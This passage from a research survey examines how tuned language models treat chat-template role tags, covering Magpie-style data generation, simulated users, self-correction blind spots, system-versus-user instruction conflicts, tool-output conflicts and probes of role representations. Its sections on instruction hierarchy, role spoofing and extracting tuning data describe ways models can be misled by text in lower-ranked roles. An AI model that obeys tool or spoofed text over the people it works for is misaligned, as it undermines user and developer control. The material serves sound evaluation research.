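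A better control would be just as unfamiliar but keep the information, for example by replacing each role tag with a new, arbitrary symbol and leaving the order of the turns unchanged. If the skill survived that change but not the removal of the tags, lost information would be the more likely cause of the failure without tags. The Alpaca format is only a rough substitute because, although it is foreign to Gemma and Llama, its headings are ordinary English words that indicate which text is the instruction and where the response begins.

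Another check is to retrain the model briefly in the new format. If this restores a skill, the model probably had it before the retraining. For example, Qwen base models did worse at mathematics under an unsuitable template, but their performance recovered with reinforcement learning. Activation patching at the template tokens largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar prompts, because the model still receives its usual prompt and the researcher changes only the activations.

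## What a tuned model writes when no assistant turn is opened

Most tests of the chat template give the model a question and score its reply. In open-ended sampling, a researcher instead gives a tuned model very little text, samples many continuations, and examines them. The prompt may be a stray phrase, such as "Actually,", or only the tokens that open a user's turn.

Prompting a tuned model with a phrase that has no chat markers tests whether it falls back to continuing text as a base model would, perhaps as a web page or a story, or acts like an assistant anyway. A prompt that opens a user's turn tests whether the model has learned what belongs after the user tag, although the usual loss never trains it to predict a user's words.

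### A request from a role tag alone

Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 chat models but not the conversations it had tuned them on. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, wanted similar data and had the models write it, in two steps:

1. The software sends the model only the tokens that come before a user's text, chiefly the user's role tag. The model writes a request and then a closing token.
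2. The software puts this request into an ordinary prompt, and the same model answers it.

The team collected 3 million pairs of requests and answers from the model with 8 billion weights and 1 million from the one with 70 billion. On four GPUs, the smaller model wrote its 3 million requests in 1.55 hours and took another 50 hours to answer them. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics.

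The pairs were good enough to train on. The team tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 of the larger model's pairs, and the resulting model won 52.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against Meta's tuned version. It was weaker at school mathematics, solving 48% of the GSM8K problems, while Meta's version solved 72%. The method also works on Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, so it doesn't depend on one company's data or template.

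The usual loss doesn't train a model to end a user's message, yet the model does end the user requests it writes. The Llama 3 format closes both speakers' messages with the same token, so training a model to end its answers may also teach it to end these requests.

Longer conversations were harder to generate. To get a follow-up request, Xu and colleagues added a new user tag after the model's answer. The model, especially the 8B one, would then sometimes "forget its role as the user", in their words. They added a system prompt to reinforce the role but don't report how often the problem occurred with or without it.

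### What the loss mask leaves possible

Xu and colleagues note that Magpie works even when developers mask the instructions during tuning. They guess that models keep an "implicit memorization" of what instructions are like, but leave the question open. Masking removes only the direct training signal for predicting instructions. The ability to write them could still come from memory of the tuning data, knowledge from pretraining, or side effects of training on answers.

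The user prompts that tuned models write come partly from memory. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that these prompts often closely resemble prompts in the models' tuning data, though seldom word for word. They also compared a Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Many of the training questions became more likely after training, some rising from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, even though that training rewards answers and has no term for predicting the questions. The researchers don't know why. A general shift toward competition mathematics may explain part of the rise, and solutions that restate the problem may also contribute.

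Much of this also comes from pretraining. Base models often continue a question with more questions, and many templates put the word "user" in the role tag. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict messages that real people sent to chatbots, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 26 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 26 tokens. None of the models in the table received a description of what the user wanted.

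| Model | WildChat, 1B | WildChat, 8B | PRISM, 1B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 37.7 | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama tuned as an assistant | 26.1 | 26.2 | 35.0 | 40.3 |
| Llama base trained on user messages | 8.3 | 5.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 |

The models in the last row learned from other people's conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. PRISM is a separate collection.

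Assistant tuning made user messages easier to predict, but the base models' scores are hard to interpret. A larger base model normally predicts text better than a smaller one, but the 8B model did far worse on WildChat. An unfamiliar format may account for much of its score. The models trained on user messages had much lower perplexities (last row), so assistant tuning teaches comparatively little about users.

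Spillover is plausible because the same weights predict the text after both tags, and the tags differ by one ordinary word. If tuning makes clear, complete chat text more likely after the assistant tag, it may do the same after the user tag. Tuning could also make the model write like an assistant in the user's turn, which would be consistent with the 8B Llama's lapses in longer conversations.

A direct test of prompt masking would tune one base model with and without it, then sample user turns from both versions. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight on prompt tokens but scored only the models' answers. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) also scored only answers, and found that masking the prompts lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score from 39.4 to 38.7. Neither study shows what the models would write as the user.

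### A user's reply to an answer

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested the user turns that models write later in a conversation. Eleven tuned models from the Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and GLM families answered questions from five benchmarks. After each answer, the software opened a new user turn and the same model continued. Another language model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human raters on 90.5% of the turns the raters checked.

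When the models always chose the most likely token, they almost never wrote a follow-up. On GSM8K, no Qwen3.5 model did so more than 1% of the time, although accuracy on the same problems rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest. The table shows the main kinds of text in the user's turn, as percentages of all turns.

| Text in the user's turn | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
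| The user's earlier prompt again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer, repeated or continued | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning how to answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen's usual mistake is to repeat the user message already in the conversation. This is not really a confusion of roles, since it is still writing a user's message. The repetition may come from its tuning data: if most of the conversations had a single exchange, the user tag would nearly always have come before an opening request. The gpt-oss models do confuse the roles. For example, after one easy problem about fabric, gpt-oss-120b began the user's turn with the marker for its analysis channel and checked whether its own answer met the formatting rules.

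Some of the successes are doubtful for the same reason. Another gpt-oss-120b turn also began with the analysis marker, then worked on part of a chemistry question that the answer had left unresolved. The judge counted it as genuine because it builds on the conversation, but it is plainly the assistant's reasoning. The follow-up rate is therefore a better measure of whether a model uses the conversation than of whether it keeps to the user's role.

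Always choosing the most likely token also hides what a model could write. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes each token's probability $p(w)$ to

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and as $T$ approaches 0 the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Suppose the first token of a user's turn starts a copy of the old prompt with probability 0.40, and each of sixty other tokens starts a different follow-up with probability 0.01. Follow-ups then make up 60% of the turns at $T = 1$, 24% at 0.7 and only 0.03% at 0.3. A low temperature favours copying because there is only one way to copy a prompt but many ways to reply to an answer.

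Qwen3.5-27B showed a similar pattern on GSM8K. It wrote follow-ups 0% of the time at temperature 0, 0.1% at 0.3, 4.5% at 0.7 and 22% at 1. But gpt-oss-120b wrote them only 0.1% of the time at temperature 1.

The team also cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer, which gives a user an obvious reason to reply. With the temperature back at 0, this raised the rate of follow-ups on GSM8K from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%. In one case, GLM wrote "Complete your answer." GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b evidently use the answer's content when they write the next user turn.

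A training experiment in the same paper provides the best evidence for spillover. Shekkizhar and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples from longer conversations about mathematics and computed the loss only on the assistant's turns. Follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on a test of instruction following, from 2% to 46% on a set of expert science questions, and from 37% to 54% on real health conversations.

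The loss never covered a user's message, so the model must have learned to write follow-ups indirectly, perhaps by learning that a conversation can continue after an answer. The tuning also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 63% to 40%, so some of the gain in follow-ups may have come from a general disruption that broke the model's habit of copying. Reinforcement learning for better collaboration preserved the model's accuracy but raised follow-ups on the first two tests to only about 10%.

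### Acting as a user and training as one

Developers often need simulated users for testing, and they usually instruct a chat model to act as one. The model still follows that instruction as an assistant, so this differs from opening a user turn. Naous and colleagues compared chat models instructed this way with UserLM-8b, which they trained from the Llama 3 8B base model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They trained it to predict each user message, instead of each assistant reply, from the conversation so far and a short description of the user's aim.

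| Measure, out of 100 | GPT-4o told to act as a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Rated human by a detector of AI text | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeping the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping the user's aim | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the role test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, did so in 61% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time. A better assistant may do worse on this test because it can answer more of the questions.

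GPT-4o also almost never ended the conversation at the right point, although it was instructed to stop once the user's aim was met. Chat models get extensive training in ending a turn, but the user normally decides when to end the conversation.

Assistant tuning also left effects that further training on more than a million examples didn't remove. When Naous and colleagues trained user models from tuned versions of Llama, the models predicted real users' messages less well than those trained from base versions. The larger tuned version was the worse starting point, with a perplexity after training of 27.3 on PRISM, compared with 18.5 for the smaller one. The team suspects this is because the synthetic text used in assistant tuning is too different from how people write.

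An assistant's measured performance depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o acted as the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Part of the drop may come from missing information, since UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the task's details, while GPT-4o conveyed about 85% when acting as the user.

### Plain text without any tags

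Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used no template. They gave sixteen tuned models 36 short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and "This article presents,". Some were only punctuation, which is close to an empty prompt. Each model wrote 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens, and another language model labelled their topics.

The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. When the opening was only punctuation, mathematics and programming were again among the most common topics.

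Without the template, gpt-oss therefore didn't write an ordinary mixture of web pages. In one sample, it guessed which programming competition a problem came from, considered several methods and listed a plan for the code. This looks much like what reasoning models learn to write in post-training. But Kwon and Zou tested no base models, so they can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining data rich in code and mathematics.

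The chat template changes how a model responds to the same words. When "Let's think step by step." was formatted as a user's message, models often asked what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, they could continue the sentence as a document on any subject. The template also affected responses to complete requests. When the two researchers asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, most answers with the template described a river or a weaver, while answers without it also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

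Traces of chat also appeared in plain text. A DeepSeek sample used a different notation for dialogue, labelling a mathematics problem "human" and its solution "gpt". One gpt-oss sample repeated a polite farewell, alternating between thanks and offers of help with no marker between the speakers. About 7% of all the samples got stuck repeating a phrase, and over 96% of those continued until the token limit.

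Four polite phrases ("let me know", "feel free to", "best regards" and "thank") appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive samples and 26.9% of those from gpt-oss. Only 10.3% of Qwen's samples were repetitive, so repetitive samples with these phrases made up about 3% of its output. The phrases are weak evidence that the assistant role persists without the template, because "best regards" and "thank" are also common in ordinary letters.

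### Returning gpt-oss-20b to plain text

Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta, found that a small amount of further training could make a gpt-oss model write ordinary web text. Writing as jxm, in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he describes a low-rank update, which restricts how a weight matrix can change:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, this means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. In three layers, Morris applied such updates to the feed-forward part, which processes each token's activation separately. In total he trained about 60 million numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion weights.

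The training data came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and had no chat template. Morris ran 1,500 steps of 16 samples each. According to VentureBeat (2025), he reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small update should restore the base model's behaviour.

Afterwards, the model wrote continuations typical of a base model. It followed "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound, and it continued "Hello! How are you doing?" as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry.

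The chat behaviour remained. Morris writes that the model still seems to work with the chat template, though he expects it to perform somewhat worse. According to VentureBeat, the model also sometimes answers like a polite chatbot when the prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". This second behaviour is weaker evidence of what post-training left behind, because base models can also answer questions in a transcript.

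A small update was enough to change how gpt-oss-20b handles plain text, which suggests that this behavior is fairly shallow. Post-training may still have changed the model substantially, because an update can make web text the most likely continuation of a plain prompt while leaving most of what the model learned about chat in place. The chat template still works, which is consistent with this, since the updated model writes one kind of text after plain prompts and another after the role tags.

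The evidence for a full return to base behaviour is thin. Morris's model card shows nine sample outputs and no measurements. He says he recovered, with some error, the base model's "distribution", meaning its probabilities for the next token. He doesn't claim to have recovered its weights. Measuring the error would require the original base model. VentureBeat reports that he planned to test the method on tuned models such as Qwen's, whose published base versions would make that measurement possible.

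## Tests that give the same text a different role label

In a relabelling test, the researcher moves a piece of text under a different role tag, for example from an assistant message to a user message, without changing the text itself. The rest of the prompt stays in the model's native template, so the test changes less than removing the template would. If the model's behaviour changes, the cause must be the tag or something that changes with it, such as where a message ends.

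Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages given to models they had trained to separate roles. Most of the tests described here use chat models as their developers released them.

### The same wrong answer in two turns

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a very small example in the Llama 3 format. Joining the pieces in each column from top to bottom gives the string, and the last row shows what the model wrote next.

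| Error in the assistant's turn | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|
| Role tag, user | Role tag, user |
| What is the answer of 1 + 1? | What is the answer of 1 + 1? |
| End-of-turn token | The answer is 3. |
| Role tag, assistant | End-of-turn token |
| The answer is 3. | Role tag, assistant |
| *Output:* end-of-turn token | *Output:* "I'm afraid that's not correct", then an explanation |

Both strings have the same five pieces. They differ only in where "The answer is 3." appears, which changes who says it. Several hypotheses about the model make predictions for this pair.

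| Hypothesis | Error in the assistant's turn | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know that 3 is wrong | no correction | no correction |
| The model judges the sentence by its content alone | correction | correction |
| The model trusts text under its own role tag | no correction | correction |
| The model checks finished messages, but not the one it is writing | no correction | correction |

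The outputs rule out the first two explanations for this example, but the last two make the same predictions. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the role separately from the position in the turn. A third string, in which the assistant's message ends after the wrong answer and the user asks for a check, could distinguish the two remaining explanations. The model would still miss the error if it accepts text because of the assistant tag, but would find it if it checks messages once they are finished.

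### Errors that models miss in their own turn

Tsui ran the two-string test on 14 open models without reasoning training, using 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The "blind spot" compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the assistant's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

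For example, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces answered 46.2% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was its own and 90.6% when it was the user's, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

That figure describes inserted errors, most of which the model would not have made. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have been unable to recognize many of the others, whichever turn they appeared in.

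The blind spot also shrinks when the role stays the same. Adding "Wait" after the error, still in the assistant's turn, reduced it by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% correct answers when the error was in its own turn, and 87% when "Wait" followed the error. The assistant tag therefore doesn't prevent correction. A simpler explanation is that the turn usually ends after a finished answer, and "Wait" makes it unlikely to end there.

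Training data fits this explanation. In ordinary instruction-tuning sets, the median response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two of the sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. After Tsui tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, the model's blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

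### *The Self-Correction Illusion*

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put the error earlier in the conversation and then asked for a check, much like the third string above. They gave a model a problem and inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a block marked as the assistant's own thought. The model continued for two turns, and they kept the problem only if the model hadn't corrected the step by then.

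They then compared five conditions, all ending with the same request to audit the reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the first, the false step appeared only in the assistant's thought. Each of the other four added a second copy, either as a user message, as a user message beginning with "Wait,", as the output of a calculator tool, or in "memory" tags inside a system message. They used a hash, a short code computed from the text, to confirm that each copy matched the original.

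The tests used the role tags from each model's own template. Qwen models use ChatML markers, and Phi-4 uses similar ones with a separator token after the role name. Llama 3.3 uses its own header tokens, and gpt-oss uses the harmony format. Gemma 3 has tags only for the user and the model, so its template turned the system message into a user message and dropped the tool message.

A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply explicitly identified the false step as wrong. The table shows the share of replies that did, with 30 problems per row. It omits the "Wait," condition.

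| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Tool output | System "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |
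| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | 30% | 97% | – | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B, mathematics | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, mathematics | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

At least one added copy raised the rate significantly in ten of the twelve rows, or nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20b and the multiple-choice puzzles, started at 77% and 67% and had less room to improve. The "Wait," message did no better than the plain user message in ten rows, even though the word helped a lot in the assistant's own turn.

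### What the controls say about the role tag

Although the text is byte-identical, the comparison with the first column is imperfect because every other column repeats the error, which could help the model find it. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy inside another thought block instead. On Qwen2.5-72B's mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the "memory" version, so repetition explains little of the increase there. They ran this control for only one of the twelve rows.

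Other controls suggest that much of the remaining effect comes from the wrapping and the word "memory". Square brackets around the second copy gave a rate of 33%, and a neutral pair of tags with no role gave 40%, about the same as a user message. Keeping the system role but replacing "memory" with a nonsense word gave only 30%, while "retrieved" gave 63% and "note" 50%. For this model, the system tag by itself seems to have added nothing beyond the effect of a visible boundary.

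The user and tool columns compare roles better, since both contain a second copy in the same place and no "memory" tags. On mathematics, Llama 3.3 identified the error in 60% of user messages and 3% of tool outputs. Only the role tag and the tool's name, "calculator", differed, so the role probably had a large effect. But on the same task, the two columns were equal for Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4, and within four points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. These models treated both user messages and tool outputs as outside claims that they could dispute.

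The measure also counts how often a model names an error, and a model can avoid an error without naming it. With the error only in its own thought, Llama 3.3 never named it on mathematics but still gave the right final answer 70% of the time. With the tool output, it named the error 3% of the time and was right 87% of the time. With the "memory" version, it named the error 87% of the time and was right 57% of the time. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Tsui scored final answers, so that study supports the claim that models often fail to recover from an error in the message they are writing. This study supports a different claim, that models often fail to mention an error in an earlier thought even when they have worked around it.

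Simply warning Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts or arithmetic might be wrong lowered its rate of explicit corrections from 17% to 3% or less. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives models much practice in responding to other speakers' claims but little in rejecting parts of their own reasoning. This explanation fits Tsui's counts of correction words, though neither study traced the behaviour to particular tuning examples.

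### An author named in words

Researchers can also leave the text where it is and change only the sentence that says who wrote it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models that a proposed answer was either their own or another assistant's, and kept the rest of the prompt identical. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised ratings of the answer's reliability by 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. When asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions with usable data corrected every answer under both labels.

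A test that no model fails can't detect a small difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to correct anything described as the model's own. Models can evidently correct such an answer when the prompt presents it as something to judge.

Naming a source made little difference in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) either. Each model received a wrong draft for a question it could answer correctly on its own. GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 switched less often, and their rates also differed by only a few points between labels.

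### When the system and the user disagree

The system tag is supposed to make a developer's instructions outrank the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six pairs of contradictory instructions that a program can check. In one prompt, the system message required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. The team also swapped the two requirements, so that a model's preference for long or short answers would not be mistaken for respect for a role. Using each pair in both arrangements with 100 tasks gave 1,200 prompts.

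When given a single instruction, the six models, all from 2024, followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system's and user's instructions conflicted, they followed only the system's 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time, averaged over several versions of the prompts. Llama 3.1 70B did so 16.4% of the time. The content of the instructions often mattered more than the role. All six models tended to choose lowercase over capitals even when both requirements were in the user's message, where neither had priority by role.

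The models could rank instructions when the text stated the ranking. Geng and colleagues labelled the two requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence giving priority to the first. With that sentence in the user's message, Llama 3.1 70B followed the higher-ranked instruction 79.7% of the time, up from 14.2% with the role tags alone. The lower score therefore wasn't due to a general inability to prioritize one instruction over another.

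*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used nine tasks covering system messages, user messages, earlier turns and tool outputs. The reference setting put all the instructions in one user message. The aligned setting spread the same instructions over several roles, and the conflict setting added a lower-ranked instruction that contradicted the main one.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
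|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The drop in the last column reflects weak priority, but also replies that carried out both instructions, which the scoring penalizes. Llama scored 89.1 at extracting verbs in the reference setting and 0 when the user also asked for a Spanish translation. The aligned column tests relabelling without any conflict. Llama lost 13.5 points there just because the instructions moved to other roles, while GPT-4o lost less than one. Both research teams note that OpenAI had trained its models on a ranking of roles, which may explain why GPT-4o did comparatively well.

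### Newer models

Later models do much better at such tests. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user. In one, the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. Average compliance with the system message was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on prompts without a conflict. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%.

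These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues. Many of the newer conflicts pair a prohibition with a request to break it, so a refusal can count as success. A short refusal fails when the system message requires at least ten sentences, as in the blog-post example. Some of the newer system messages also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. On a matched set of prompts, average compliance was 78.3% with a plain rule and 93.2% with such additions. GPT 5.4 reached 98.4% with the plain rule alone.

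The improvement varies by role. When a tool's output contradicted the user, average compliance with the user was 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on these conflicts, and Qwen3 235B scored 5.4%.

### Separating the tag from the order

A high score still doesn't prove that the tag is responsible, because the system message also comes first. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, therefore compared each conflict with a version that had both instructions in the user's message. The effect of the system role is the difference between two rates:

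$$\Delta = P(\text{follows 1} \mid \text{1 in system, 2 in user}) - P(\text{follows 1} \mid \text{both in user})$$

Suppose a model follows the first instruction 60% of the time when the user gives both instructions, and 80% of the time when the first is in the system message instead. Then $\Delta$ is +0.20. If both rates are 80%, $\Delta$ is zero, and the seemingly good score is not due to the system tag.

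The team tested 41 pairs of instructions on eight models, all of which followed single instructions at least 94% of the time. The role had a clear positive effect on Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19). It had almost no effect on Gemma 4 E2B (−0.03) or Gemma 3 27B (+0.02). Gemma 3's template has no system tag to detect, so it is a useful check on the method.

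Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models were less likely to follow an instruction when it was moved into the system message, with effects from −0.15 to −0.29. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest negative effect and followed the system message in only 10% of all conflicts.

This could mean that these models give the system role less authority than the user role. Or the boundary between messages may weaken the first instruction, whatever the roles. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that the first of two conflicting instructions usually won when both were in one message, but lost part of its lead when they were in separate messages. This held in all 26 combinations of model and mode tested, from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss families. The study also tested the real system role against a label for that role written in the text. The label won in all 24 Qwen combinations but in neither gpt-oss model.

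### Misreading a role or giving it little weight

If a model behaves the same way under two role tags, it may have failed to tell the roles apart, or it may have identified them correctly but treated them as equally important. Stronger role signals, such as position gaps or role vectors, could help with the first problem. The second calls for training examples that show whose instructions should take priority.

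One way to test whether a model reads role labels is to ask it who wrote a message, since no instructions then compete for priority. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who had written it. Only seven recognized the assistant message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for user or system messages.

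They also devised a number-guessing game to test whether models act on the source of a message without being asked who wrote it. In the message, the writer says they have chosen the secret number. If the message is tagged as the model's own, the model should tell the user to guess, and if it is tagged as the user's, the model should guess. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B acted differently depending on the source. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and a small MiMo model could identify who wrote a message but did not take different roles in the game, so their behaving the same way under both tags didn't mean that they had misread the tag.

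A wrong answer about the source doesn't prove that the model misread it, either. Li and colleagues found six models that failed to recognize their own messages when asked, although their activations distinguished those messages from others. But models do misread sources. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models, when asked what kind of message a passage came from, often went by its content or formatting instead of its true role tag.

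## Probing studies: how each token's role is represented

Asking a model who wrote a message can't establish whether it registered the role tag, so researchers also use role probes, which read the role from the model's activations.

In real conversations, the style of a text almost always matches its role tag. User messages contain questions and requests, and a reasoning model's private notes contain sentences like "The user wants a short answer." A probe trained on these conversations could therefore score well just by detecting style. If it then labeled a note in a user message as reasoning, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had confused the roles or the probe had learned to recognize notes.

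### The same text under five tags

Ye and colleagues avoided this by using identical text for every role. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from two collections of pretraining text, C4 and Dolma 3. They placed a copy of each passage under each of five role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens, for each model.

The team left out the activations of the tag tokens, so the probe had to learn how a tag affects the activations of the words after it.

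A token's position could also reveal its role. Many reasoning models put a block of reasoning before the answer in the assistant's message, so the assistant's copy of a passage comes later in the string than the other roles' copies. To control for this, the team filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the string for the other roles.

At each layer $\ell$, the probe turns the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ of token $t$ into a probability for each role $r$:

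$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{e^{\,w_{\ell,r}\cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r}}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{\ell,r'}\cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and constants $b$. The probability is the token's score for that role, and a passage's score is the average over its tokens. Ye and colleagues call the user score "Userness" and the reasoning score "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

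Suppose the weighted sums for one token are 3 for reasoning, 1 for assistant and 0 for the other three roles. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 25.8. Dividing each exponential by this total gives scores of 78% for reasoning, 11% for assistant and 4% for each of the others. Scores always add up to 100% because the probe has no option for "none of these", so it assigns a role even to text without a tag.

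Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and mainly report results from the middle layers. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations with correct tags. That check can't show whether a probe responds to tags or to style, since both indicate the same role in such conversations. Distinguishing the two requires text whose tags are missing or wrong.

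### One conversation with correct, missing and wrong tags

The first such test used gpt-oss-20b and a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran the model on the conversation with its correct tags, with every tag removed, and with the whole conversation inside one user message. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored for its original role.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
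|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the reasoning score was only 3% on the user's messages and 5% on the assistant's answers, so a probe trained on neutral web text transferred to dialogue. But neither removing the tags nor using wrong ones changed the scores much. When the whole conversation was tagged as user text, the user score was 2% on the model's reasoning and 1% on its answers.

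The probe could not have learned the style of reasoning from its training data, so for untagged reasoning to score 83%, its style must affect the activations similarly to the reasoning tag. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the model does not represent text tagged as reasoning separately from text that sounds like reasoning.

### User messages inside tool tags

To check that the result wasn't specific to one conversation or model, the team took 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human-written messages but had each model write its own answers, so that the assistant text was in its usual style. Then they compared the correctly tagged conversations with versions that put the whole conversation in a tool message.

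| Model | User text, user tags: user score | User text, tool tags: user score | User text, tool tags: tool score | Assistant text, assistant tags: assistant score | Assistant text, tool tags: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
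| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

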